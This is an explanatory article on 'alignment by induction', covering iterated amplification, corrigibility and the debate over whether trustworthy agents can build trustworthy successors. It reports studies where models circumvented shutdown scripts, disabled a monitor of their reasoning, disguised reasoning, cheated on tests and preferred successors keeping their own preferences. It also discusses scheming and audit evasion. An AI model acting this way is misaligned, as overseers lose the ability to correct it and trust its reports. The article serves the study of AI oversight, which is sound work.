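# Alignment by induction: whether small, checked steps can produce an AI that is trustworthy with more power than its overseers

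## The question and the terms it is put in

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems try to do what the people responsible for them want. In the usual method, people rate what a system does and train it toward the behaviour they rated well. But people can only rate work they understand, and many researchers expect that AI systems will eventually do work no person can follow and be able to resist correction.

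Alignment by induction is a plan for getting past that limit in stages. People start with a weak agent (an AI that takes actions rather than only answering questions) that they can check themselves. That agent helps them build and check a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on until they have an agent they have good reason to trust even though it could overpower them. The best-known version comes from Paul Christiano, who in 2021 was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

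Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim their leading models have already contributed to their own development. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that the main plan of many AI companies is to automate safety research. If AI systems are going to build and vet their successors, it matters whether trust in each system can justify trust in the next.

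### The proof and the plan

In mathematics, induction is a way of proving a claim about infinitely many cases with two short arguments. For example, it can prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The base case is n = 1, which holds because 1 = 1². The inductive step assumes that the claim holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it to the sum gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. Since repeatedly adding 1 gets from 1 to any positive whole number, the claim holds for every n, and we don't have to check each case separately.

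The plan for AI copies this form. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and an early critic of the plan, set it out compactly in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He writes H for a human, A[0] for the starting agent, and defines every later agent by the rule

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Amplification combines the human and many copies of the current agent into a stronger but slower system. Distillation then trains a new, faster agent to match or satisfy that system.

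A chain of five agents, based on Clymer's remarks in the discussion of his post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, illustrates this. Suppose that A[0] faithfully simulates a first-rate researcher working for three months. Copies of A[0] together build A[1], which simulates the same researcher working for six months, and they check that it is as good and as honest as that researcher would be. A[1] does the same for A[2], which simulates a year of work, A[2] for A[3] (two years), and A[3] for A[4] (four years). Humans have examined A[0] closely, but their trust in A[4] depends on four links of which they saw rather little. If the chain continued and every link doubled the span, twelve links would lead from three months to a little over a thousand years of work.

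Clymer said this scheme was probably very suboptimal and that he chose it because it is simple to talk about. His point was that no agent in the chain ever has to deal with a successor very different from itself.

The analogy to a mathematical proof is imperfect. The algebra above proves the step for every n, but nobody has a general proof that a trustworthy agent will build a trustworthy successor. Somebody has to check each link, and checks can miss things. An agent can also be mostly trustworthy, or trustworthy in every situation anyone thought to try, whereas a sum either equals n² or does not.

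### The terms

An overseer is the person, group or AI that judges an agent's conduct and can correct it. In the example, humans oversee A[0], and copies of A[1] oversee A[2], with humans supervising the copies at some level. A successor is the next, more capable agent in the chain.

Power means what an agent could bring about if it tried, including things its overseers do not want. The danger comes from power, but people usually measure skill at set tasks, which is different. A mediocre office assistant with the passwords to a hospital's servers has far more power than a chess program that beats every grandmaster.

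The preserved property is the feature that every agent must have and pass on for the induction to work. In the proof about odd numbers, it is that the sum equals n². In Alex Zhu's account of Christiano's plan, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the property is corrigibility: an agent's disposition to help its overseers, keep them informed and in control, and accept correction. Zhu describes it as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and whether one is cautious enough. Corrigibility is appealing partly because engineers improve a design by testing it, understanding what went wrong and fixing it, and an agent that is not corrigible generally has incentives to interfere with that process. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* grants this point before criticising the larger picture.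 Christiano also hopes that corrigibility will be passed on from one agent to the next. In a passage that *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes, he argues that a corrigible agent will prefer to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it has not yet got those preferences quite right.

Scheming means behaving well under observation to pursue other aims later. In Clymer's example, a simulated researcher decides to do all its six-month tasks safely and to defect only once it has the job of creating the next agent, so its record until then would look perfect.

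A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested an agent and those in which it acts. For example, a self-driving car trained in California might later have to drive in snow. For a chain of agents, the shift that matters is the move to harder work and wider powers. The plan divides this one enormous shift into many small ones.

People who favour some version of the plan disagree about what "trustworthy" means. Zhu's FAQ aims fairly modestly for assistants that only try to help their operators and never attempt to kill or manipulate them. Such an assistant might do ten years' work by a thousand competent people, much faster and at far lower cost, but there is no promise that it would prevent wars or dictatorships. Clymer, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, wants more: agents that people could trust with arbitrarily broad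 freedom of action. These agents would be comparable to emulations of the most trustworthy and competent people alive, and would solve what remains of the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, thinks that AI to which one would happily give more or less arbitrary power is the wrong standard to focus on. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets a standard somewhere between these. The AIs to which people defer, and their successors, should deal with the risks of powerful AI without seizing power, and should leave humans in control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

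All of these have a minimum in common, which is that the agent does not turn its power against its overseers when it could.

### Two senses of a small step

"Small step" can mean that the successor is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. It can also mean that the agent can easily work out any new ideas the step requires from what it already understands.

Capability can rise a great deal with few new ideas. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 on nearly the same design as GPT-2, with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it was far more capable. New ideas can also extend what people can do without any change in their brains. The mathematicians who had calculus in 1700 were born with the same kind of brain as those who lacked it in 1650, yet they could solve problems that had been out of reach.

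The plan needs steps that are small in capability, because an overseer can only judge a successor that is not too far ahead of it. Much of the dispute is about a separate question, which is whether the plan can also succeed with only small advances in ideas. Zhu's FAQ argues that it can, because hard and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones, so a reasoner above some threshold will reach them if it can reflect for long enough. Others think that alignment depends on large insights. One reply to Zhu's *My take on agent foundations* (2018) compares AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. They may eventually get something off the planet with enough trial and error, but if the rocket has to work the first time, they had better do the basic research.

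So a chain could increase capability in arbitrarily small steps and still reach a link where the agents need a theory that none of them has. Smaller links might or might not help, depending on how insights come about.

### The six premises

For the plan to work, six things have to be true.

1. People can get a trustworthy starting agent.
2. Some property both passes from each agent to its successor and is enough for trust.
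3. Each agent can check its successor.
4. Errors do not build up along the chain.
5. Steps of this kind can reach every competence that the plan needs.
6. What overseers observe at lower power still holds at greater power.

Premise 1, the base case, is easy to underrate. The starting agent has to be capable enough to do real work on its successor, and humans have to establish that it is trustworthy without help from an earlier agent.

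Premises 2 and 3 make up the inductive step. Premise 2 requires a property that both justifies trust and passes reliably from each agent to the next. A property might pass on very reliably but be too limited to justify trust. It might also justify trust but fail to pass on, as in Armstrong's objection that an agent may be nice only because it is weak. Premise 3 requires the overseer to be able to tell a good successor from a bad one, because good intentions alone don't make it a useful checker. In the five-agent chain, this depends on whether about ten copies of a researcher with three months each could verify the work of one who had six, and Clymer bets that they could.

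Premise 4 has no counterpart in the proof about odd numbers, where the sum is exactly right every time. Agents and checks are imperfect, so small losses at each link might add up over a long chain unless later agents notice and repair them.

The two senses of a small step matter most in premise 5. An agent that vets its successor needs more than technical skill. It must know when its own thinking is reliable, and it may have to reason well about questions that have no agreed method, such as what it means to help someone whose wishes are confused.

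Premise 6 concerns evidence. Once overseers can no longer correct an agent, they rely on what they saw while they still could. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who has only his daughters' past conduct to judge how they will treat him once he has given them his kingdom. No one can run a clean test of that situation. A chain might satisfy the other five premises, as far as anyone could tell, and still fail at the handover, when humans come to rely on AI judgement that they can no longer check or reverse.

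The premises depend on one another. An agent that lacks some competence (premise 5) will have trouble checking a successor whose work depends on it (premise 3), and gaps in the checking are one way for errors to get in (premise 4). A defender of the argument can reduce the demands on humans by having them build only one AI that they can trust, which then builds its successors. But the argument still needs the premises, because that AI will have to rely on the same things when it builds them.

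### The people in the dispute

Much of the argument has taken place on the discussion forum LessWrong, often in the comments under posts. Christiano and Clymer defend versions of the plan there, and Armstrong has questioned what each agent is supposed to pass on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is its best-known opponent. He compared Clymer's proposal to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the people at the bottom supposedly in real charge of a government. He also doubts the base case, because he thinks an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer answered that he does not expect the people at the start to be able to restrain the agents at the end. He thinks justified trust, rather than control, passes along the chain.

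Wei Dai has questioned for years whether AI systems built this way would reason well about philosophy and about what people really want. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he worried that an overseer that learns in small, safe chunks would be overly literal, without a common-sense grasp of language or independent judgement about its user's needs.

More recently, Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Raemon, has argued that getting safely from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI may well take a competence in "technical philosophy" that AI companies lack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is sceptical. He thinks humans only need to reach an AI that is seriously aligned, more capable than they are and not too short of time, and that this AI can then supply whatever philosophical competence the later steps require. Carlsmith, who now works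 at Anthropic, thinks handing alignment research to AI could go wrong in many ways. He still concludes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should try extremely hard to make it work, partly because there may be a great deal of research to do and little time to do it in.

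## What each agent must pass on to the next

In the proof about odd numbers, the property that passes from each n to the next is an equation that means the same thing for n = 3 as for n = 3 million. It is much less clear that "trustworthy" means the same thing for a weak agent as for a strong one. If it doesn't, a chain of agents could pass every check and still end with an agent nobody wanted.

### Niceness and weakness

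Niceness may not be enough for each agent to pass on. If A[0] helps people and doesn't hurt them, it seems a reasonable judge of whether A[1] will do the same, and so on up the chain. But Armstrong objected to Christiano that an agent may be nice only because it lacks power or because certain plans have not occurred to it. For example, an office assistant who has never had access to the company's bank account has never stolen from it, but that is weak evidence about what the assistant would do with access. Each step adds power, so it may remove what made the last agent safe.

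Christiano answered with a different definition, under which an aligned agent avoids unaligned actions and also judges stronger agents in a way that keeps them aligned and ensures that they judge their own successors the same way, and so on down the chain. The inductive step then holds almost by definition, because if A[n] has this property, it approves A[n+1] only if A[n+1] has it too.

Armstrong agreed that this works as an induction, but he found it far less intuitive than niceness. The difficulty has moved to the base case. People who examine A[0] must now establish how it behaves, that any stronger agent it approves will be aligned, and that whatever that agent approves will also be aligned, even though nobody has built these later agents.

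He then guessed at what would happen to any property that people might propose, and expected one of four outcomes.

The property may not pass from one agent to the next. A commenter illustrated this with an AI whose only fault is how much energy it uses. A[0] uses one watt, and each successor uses ten times as much as its predecessor, so A[n] uses 10ⁿ watts. A[3] uses a kilowatt, which is harmless. A[10] uses ten gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and A[19] would need more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No agent has a fault that its predecessor lacked, but the early ones used a harmless amount of energy only because they were small.

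If A[0] started with a complete and correct account of what is good for people, it could pass that account on to A[1], and the induction would work. But the induction would contribute nothing to alignment, because somebody would have solved the hard problem before the first step.

A property may pass from each agent to the next but be too narrow to prevent harm. Suppose that every agent must halt within a second of receiving a signed order. Engineers can define this requirement, test it and impose it on each successor. An agent could meet it and still do enormous harm before anyone thought to send the order.

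Finally, the property may pass on and lead to a good result, but with only one or two steps contributing to it. Armstrong's example was a goal that would be good once somebody had solved a few specific problems. People could create a few levels of higher intelligence to solve them, with physical or motivational constraints for safety in the meantime. Armstrong thought this outcome less likely than the other three.

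One commenter agreed with him about agents that maximise a simple utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. For such agents, either the score is right from the start or something bad happens. But the early agents in Christiano's scheme needn't be like that. An agent could want to help people, know that it doesn't know how best to do so, and therefore ask them and defer to them. Learning what people really want might take many steps, and the induction would matter at every one. Another commenter doubted that A[n] would be able enough to tell whether A[n+1] had the property, and added that small chances of failure would multiply along the chain. A third remarked that the human is A[−1], with parents at A[−2], so the induction has no valid start. Nobody has tested whether the humans at the start of the chain would stay nice with far more power either.

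### The case for corrigibility

An agent that wants to help but knows it doesn't know how is close to what Christiano calls corrigible. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he also asks such an agent to ensure that his AI systems continue to help him and keep him in control. Corrigibility in this sense includes passing corrigibility on to the next agent, as his answer to Armstrong requires.

Other people use "corrigibility" more narrowly, often for an agent's willingness to let people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015: the agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

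Passing on alignment alone is not enough, because *Paul's research agenda FAQ* concedes that alignment blurs through layers of delegation. If a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on, the one a hundred layers down will probably have a very distorted idea of what the person at the top cares about. This can happen quickly, even when every agent is trying to help. Suppose the owner of YouTube wants more revenue. One group of agents proposes the subgoal of more views, and another pursues views without knowing what they are for, perhaps by counting each of them three times. A corrigible agent is also cautious about whether it is helping, so it checks with its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of, though it may not always be able to tell when it is unsure.

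Christiano's version of corrigibility also depends on why the agent defers. Two robots might both switch off when their owner presses the button, but for different reasons. The first shares the owner's long-term values and has worked out that switching off serves them. If its idea of those values is even slightly wrong, it may one day calculate that ignoring the button serves them better, which would make it the owner's adversary. The second acts on what the owner wants now, and the owner wants it to switch off. Christiano calls the second kind of agent act-based. He thinks such agents escape the usual argument that a capable agent will protect its goals, because the owner also has preferences about whether the agent does that.

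He argues that corrigibility has a simple core. Human values are complicated, but an agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. He also argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising the deception, and that smarter agents will get better at such judgements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related key hope, that there may be a clear line between agents that are truly corrigible and agents that only appear so. If so, training might produce corrigibility that carries over to new situations.

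Christiano also claims that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it copies the distortion. A corrigible agent may misunderstand its overseer too, but it knows that the overseer would want fewer errors, so it tries to build successors that make fewer. Many different starting points therefore lead toward the same place, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares the chain of agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble doesn't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

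*Paul's research agenda FAQ* supports this with an analogy to extreme caution. People who are very worried about things going wrong want to learn about more ways that could happen, and what they learn makes them even more cautious.

The claim is more modest than the picture of the ravine suggests, because Christiano says that some small changes to a mind would tip it out. The task, he says, is to design agents whose likely successors avoid those changes. He grants that corrigibility learned through training is open to all the usual failures of trained systems. He put the chance that corrigibility is a clean concept people can state in advance at maybe 50–50. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

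### Learning it in small pieces

Amplification usually works by breaking a task into parts and giving each part to a copy of the agent. Wei Dai objects in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that corrigibility might be lost when tasks are divided this way. He compares the problem to translation. A good translator has a great deal of knowledge that she can't put into words and can only use when she reads a whole sentence in context. If a manager gives each word to a different worker, that knowledge is lost, however skilled the workers are. Dai thinks that being helpful while keeping someone in control draws on the same kind of knowledge, such as a sense of what people tend to mean and how to balance a request against the user's other concerns.

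Christiano had already accepted that breaking tasks down would lose some abilities, but he hoped the system could recover them by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai objected that showing people large chunks, such as long and strange arguments, risks corrupting their judgement, which the system would then learn from, while using small chunks would lose the information again.

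Dai and Christiano then discussed what counts as corrigible. Dai described an AI that is asked to make money and hacks undetectably into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he expected a competent agent to avoid. He would call it a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it knew that discovery would bring correction. He thinks an agent can avoid this second kind of failure more reliably, because it has to take an active step to fail that way. Dai later added a note that he had not used "corrigible" quite as Christiano does.

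This reply helps because "never hides anything to escape correction" is a narrower property than "understands and serves its user", so it should be easier to pass on. But narrowing the property also moves corrigibility closer to Armstrong's third outcome, in which the property survives but is too narrow. Christiano's plan also requires the agents to be competent enough to land in the basin, and corrigibility in his sense doesn't provide that competence.

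Even the smaller property can be lost when agents divide up a task. Christiano said the agents should ask what to do given their best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more. He warned that they should never ask which behaviour is best according to those values, because an agent that reasons backwards from them might include a step that stops the user from interfering. He thought an agent following this rule could probably keep the wish to stay corrigible through all its reasoning, but he wasn't sure.

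### Deference against the grain

Yudkowsky also suspects that corrigibility has a simple core. He doubts that training can find it by selecting thought processes that look corrigible over a short range of capability, because he thinks deference conflicts with capable goal pursuit. An agent is less likely to achieve almost any goal if someone changes the goal or switches the agent off. An agent that is good at finding ways to achieve things will therefore keep finding reasons to prevent this, and its deference has to hold against all of them. He worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent.

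Christiano replies that people would supervise the agent's steps of reasoning, and that corrigibility would shape how it reasons rather than being a principle it reconsiders. This answers the objection if training does shape its reasoning that deeply, which is a large part of what the two of them disagree about.

A popular way around the problem is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about their preferences. But the agent then has reason to defer only on the things it is uncertain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, which comes from MIRI, through an imaginary AI that is supposed to serve human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain about the colour but not about making paperclips.

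A comment under *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* compares an AI that refuses to commit murder with an AI that wants more people to be alive. The first follows a rule about its own conduct and won't necessarily build a successor that follows the same rule, whereas the second has a reason to give its successor the same aim. If corrigibility is only a rule of the form "I don't resist correction", it may not carry over to the agent's successor. Turning it into an aim, such as "future agents accept correction", would give the agent a reason to resist an overseer who wanted to change that aim.

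Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that corrigibility is hard to combine with other goals and concludes that it should be the only one. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) develops this idea for the large models that companies now train. An agent whose only goal is to empower its overseers, without manipulating them, has no separate goal for them to interfere with. Harms expects a basin of attraction here too, but he doesn't share Christiano's hope that corrigibility will emerge by itself from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms thinks that essentially no empirical work has followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the idea in practice.

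### Faults that testing doesn't reveal

The basin argument assumes that somebody notices the remaining faults. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this to building a cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the ship must also survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and more lake tests won't help with that. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and they need to understand each fault they fix instead of tinkering until it goes away.

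The essay gives examples of faults that could stay hidden until an AI has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. An agent might behave well by imagining what its overseer would say, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. This works in every early test but stops working once the agent knows more than its overseer about everything. Even if the agent is perfectly honest when its developers ask about its flaws, it could be unable to warn them, because it has never been in that position either.

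Defenders can reply that every fault people catch improves the odds, and that people can make the change slowly and test throughout. The essay accepts that catching faults helps at the margin, but expects the benefit to run out quickly. A capable agent that found it would rather not be corrigible could pass the tests, and training against a visible fault may only hide it. The essay therefore concludes that the approach is nearly certain to fail. The argument that testing has limits is sound, but "nearly certain" is less well supported because it rests on a gut estimate of how many hidden faults are plausible. The essay itself says that imagining faults can lead to an overestimate of the risk.

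Another critic of the basin argument imagines an AI that is loyal to two people. It decides to help one of them unless that person tries to hurt the other. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless and probably won't come up, and the basin argument doesn't explain what would make it corrigible again. The critic admits that this is a made-up story about a humanlike mind, and adds that the original argument seems to be one too.

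### Formal definitions

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility precisely enough to prove things about it, which would help both sides of that exchange. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it knew that changes to its goal, sent through the proper channels, would never take effect, so the agent gains nothing from preventing those changes.

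Hudson then shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent gets a free option to refuse updates, so it has no reason to pay for other ways of blocking them. Its new reward for an action is

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if i = accept, and Q(s, a, refuse) if i = refuse.

Here s is the situation, a is the action and i is the agent's choice about updates. Q is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent optimizes only this immediate reward, but Q includes the long-term consequences, so the agent still plans sensibly.

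For example, suppose a robot can walk straight to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or take a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Under the original goal, walking straight there is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9 either way. If its makers only forbid refusal, the robot takes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new reward, walking straight there and accepting requests is worth 10 + δ and the detour at most 9 + δ, so the robot walks straight there and lets people switch it off.

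To cover successors, Hudson defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. This has the same form as Christiano's answer to Armstrong. The transformation now penalises any action that creates an agent without this property by more than the agent could gain from it. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible. Because the penalty applies only to the agent's own act of building, it doesn't give the agent a reason to control what others build later. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. In a real chain somebody has to recognise those actions, which is most of the work of checking a successor.

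Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, by prompting rather than training them. The models had to write code for tests that they could only pass by cheating. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could answer if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to about 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases. The models therefore became much more willing to accept shutdown but behaved no better otherwise, as one should expect from a property of this kind.

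*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes more in the definition. It scores an agent separately on deference, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing its task, weighted so that earlier items take priority over later ones. The paper proves that this ensures corrigibility, even for agents that modify themselves, as long as the scores are accurate. Getting accurate scores is then an ordinary but unsolved machine learning problem. According to the paper, its suggested tests of truthfulness and side effects work for short chats, but agents working for hours with tools will need richer data.

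### Tests on current models

Most experiments on corrigibility test whether a model will stop when told to. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, thirteen models solved maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With an instruction to comply with shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models once the instructions included how to comply. Thorstad concludes that this is poor evidence that an AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since nothing harmful was at stake and most cases of resistance came from one model.

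*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models comply with shutdown requests across many scenarios rather than one. The researchers inserted requests into records of agents at work and let the model under test check a signature to see whether a request was genuine. They tested seven recent models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, using each of six wordings at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' conversations. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the task.

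The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent would read. For command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues report:

| Model | Ignored genuine requests, with signature check | Ignored genuine requests, without it | Obeyed fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
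| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Corrigibility requires an agent to know who its overseer is. This is harder in a chain of agents, because most of the instructions an agent receives will come from other agents. When models had no way to check who was asking, those that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) examines the same tension with a benchmark of twelve models, measuring how far one instruction from a user can move a model away from the action it would have preferred.

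Stopping on request is only a small part of corrigibility. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models' stated preferences were less open to future changes in their values. That trend is worrying for a plan in which every successor is more capable than the last. But according to the paper, the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes.

The experiment that comes closest to testing premise 2 is in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026). Hao and Ho asked five open-weight models to imagine that they had built a much more capable successor and were about to retire. The models could make the successor follow the operator, continue as a version of themselves, or put their own instructions above the operator's. They chose to have it follow the operator 96% of the time.

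Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements, so a check of the training data for bad values would have found nothing. Versions that learned to identify with their own parameters, or with the one running process, still chose the operator about 85% of the time. Versions that learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and mostly chose to make the successor their continuation instead.

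Even the original models were less deferential when Hao and Ho asked them to choose a successor's configuration. When the options differed in whether the successor kept the model's current preferences, the models chose to keep them 98% of the time. If those preferences were slightly wrong, the successor would inherit the error, and a corrigible agent is supposed to avoid copying such distortions. All of these were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do with a real successor to train.

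## The first agent, and how it trains and checks its successor

To start a chain, people need a first agent they can trust without help from an earlier one (premise 1). Each agent must then be able to tell a good successor from a bad one for the chain to continue (premise 3). Christiano proposes meeting both requirements through iterated amplification, in which the amplified agent (a human working with many copies of the current agent) trains and checks the successor.

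### One round of iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train agents that answer questions. A human takes a question that is too hard for the agent, asks copies of the agent a series of easier questions, and combines their answers. The developers then train a new agent to give the combined answers directly, and the next round uses copies of this new agent.

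The teamwork doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the new agent can still learn from them. Nobody needs to write down a formula for a good answer either. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. Some copies could estimate costs while others work out which groups of passengers would get poor service, and the human decides how much each consideration matters. Christiano and colleagues hope the new agent will learn these value judgements along with the skill.

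Suppose a doctor has a research assistant, A[0], that can read one clinical trial and summarise it well in a minute. She wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes, and sixty trials have tested it. She gives each trial to a copy of A[0], has other copies look for mistakes in the summaries, and decides with their help how much weight the small trials deserve. This takes an afternoon, but the answer is much better than one copy could produce in a minute. After many afternoons like this, developers train A[1] to give an answer of nearly the same quality in a minute.

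A[1] is now better than a single A[0], but not as good as the doctor with all her copies and an afternoon to spend. Writing < for "is less capable than", the order is

A[0] < A[1] < Amplify(H, A[0]).

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes amplifying the agent as two steps forward and distilling it as one step back. The second inequality makes checking possible. A lone A[0] might not be able to follow what A[1] did, but the team can break that work into parts and examine them. If A[1] passes, copies of it form the next team, which is stronger again and can check A[2].

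The developers have to make sure this order holds for the skills that matter. If A[1] became better than the whole team at guessing what impresses doctors, it could mislead them even if it were worse at everything else.

### Random audits

A[1] produces answers much faster than the team can check them closely. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes that the team pick a few answers at random, examine them very thoroughly, and penalise A[1] severely if it finds any attempt at subversion. Tax authorities similarly audit few people, but most people won't risk cheating if they expect a heavy fine.

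Let p be the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit detects the subversion. If A[1] would gain G by getting away with it and lose L if the team caught it, subversion doesn't pay when

pdL > (1 − pd)G.

If the team audits 1% of answers and detects 90% of the subversion in them, L has to be about 110 times G. If it detects only 10%, L has to be about 1,000 times G. No penalty is large enough for subversion that the team can never detect.

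*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified model inspects the model during training, whenever the target that the model is learning to imitate changes. This could catch a fault before the new agent starts work.

The comparison with taxes is imperfect because a penalty in training changes the agent's parameters, whereas a fine leaves the taxpayer the same person. The penalty might produce an agent that no longer wants to deceive anyone, or one that deceives people only when it is confident that nobody will check. An agent that behaves well only because it expects audits isn't corrigible in Christiano's sense, and it has no reason to make its own successor corrigible.

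### The auditor needs to know the reasons

Yudkowsky gives an example of why testing results isn't enough. Suppose people ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily confirm that the program solves cubes by running it. It is much harder to confirm that it doesn't also do something else, such as manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

The same thing could happen with A[1]. If doctors gave higher ratings to tidy conclusions, A[1] could learn to leave out trials with awkward results. Every sentence in its report might still be true, so the team has to notice that a trial is missing. It also has to find out why A[1] left the trial out, because there could be a good reason, such as the trial's faulty method of measuring strokes.

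Christiano calls the solution informed oversight. The overseer should be smarter than the agent and understand enough of its thinking to recognise when an action has a bad purpose. For example, he suggests the agent could share parameters with a second model that explains what the agent is doing. According to the FAQ, developers would also train the agent to answer questions about its reasons in as much detail as the overseer wants. The hope is that honest answers will be the easiest way to satisfy the overseer, since a false explanation has to fit everything else the overseer can check.

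The FAQ concedes that nothing guarantees this. It says that turning an agent's thinking into descriptions people can understand is a major open problem. The team also can't assume that A[1] thinks the way the team did. Christiano and colleagues point out that A[1] may solve the task in a completely different way, because it learns only from the questions and final answers. It might therefore contain nothing that corresponds to the doctor's sixty summaries.

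Informed oversight also depends on the rest of the induction, because the smarter overseer has to come from amplifying an agent that is already trustworthy. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if informed oversight proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small problems. In one, the task was to find where an item would be after a shuffle of up to 64 items was repeated as many as 63 times. The system breaks a question about 20 shuffles into two smaller ones: where the item is after 10, and where an item starting from that place would be after another 10. The agent began by answering at random. It first learned to answer questions about two or three shuffles, which the amplified agent could work out by looking up single shuffles. These answers then helped with longer sequences.

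The other problems involved finding the shortest route through a network, finding which tree in a forest a point belonged to, working through a series of definitions, and adding up the values that matched a pattern. In every case a hand-written program, rather than a human, split up the questions. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate that program so that they could call the program less often.

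The agents learned all five problems without seeing the correct answers to the full questions. They learned almost as quickly as agents that did see them, though each question took about twice as much computation. The researchers called the hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If people can split up real questions as well as the program did, they may need to supply far less guidance than if they answered every question themselves.

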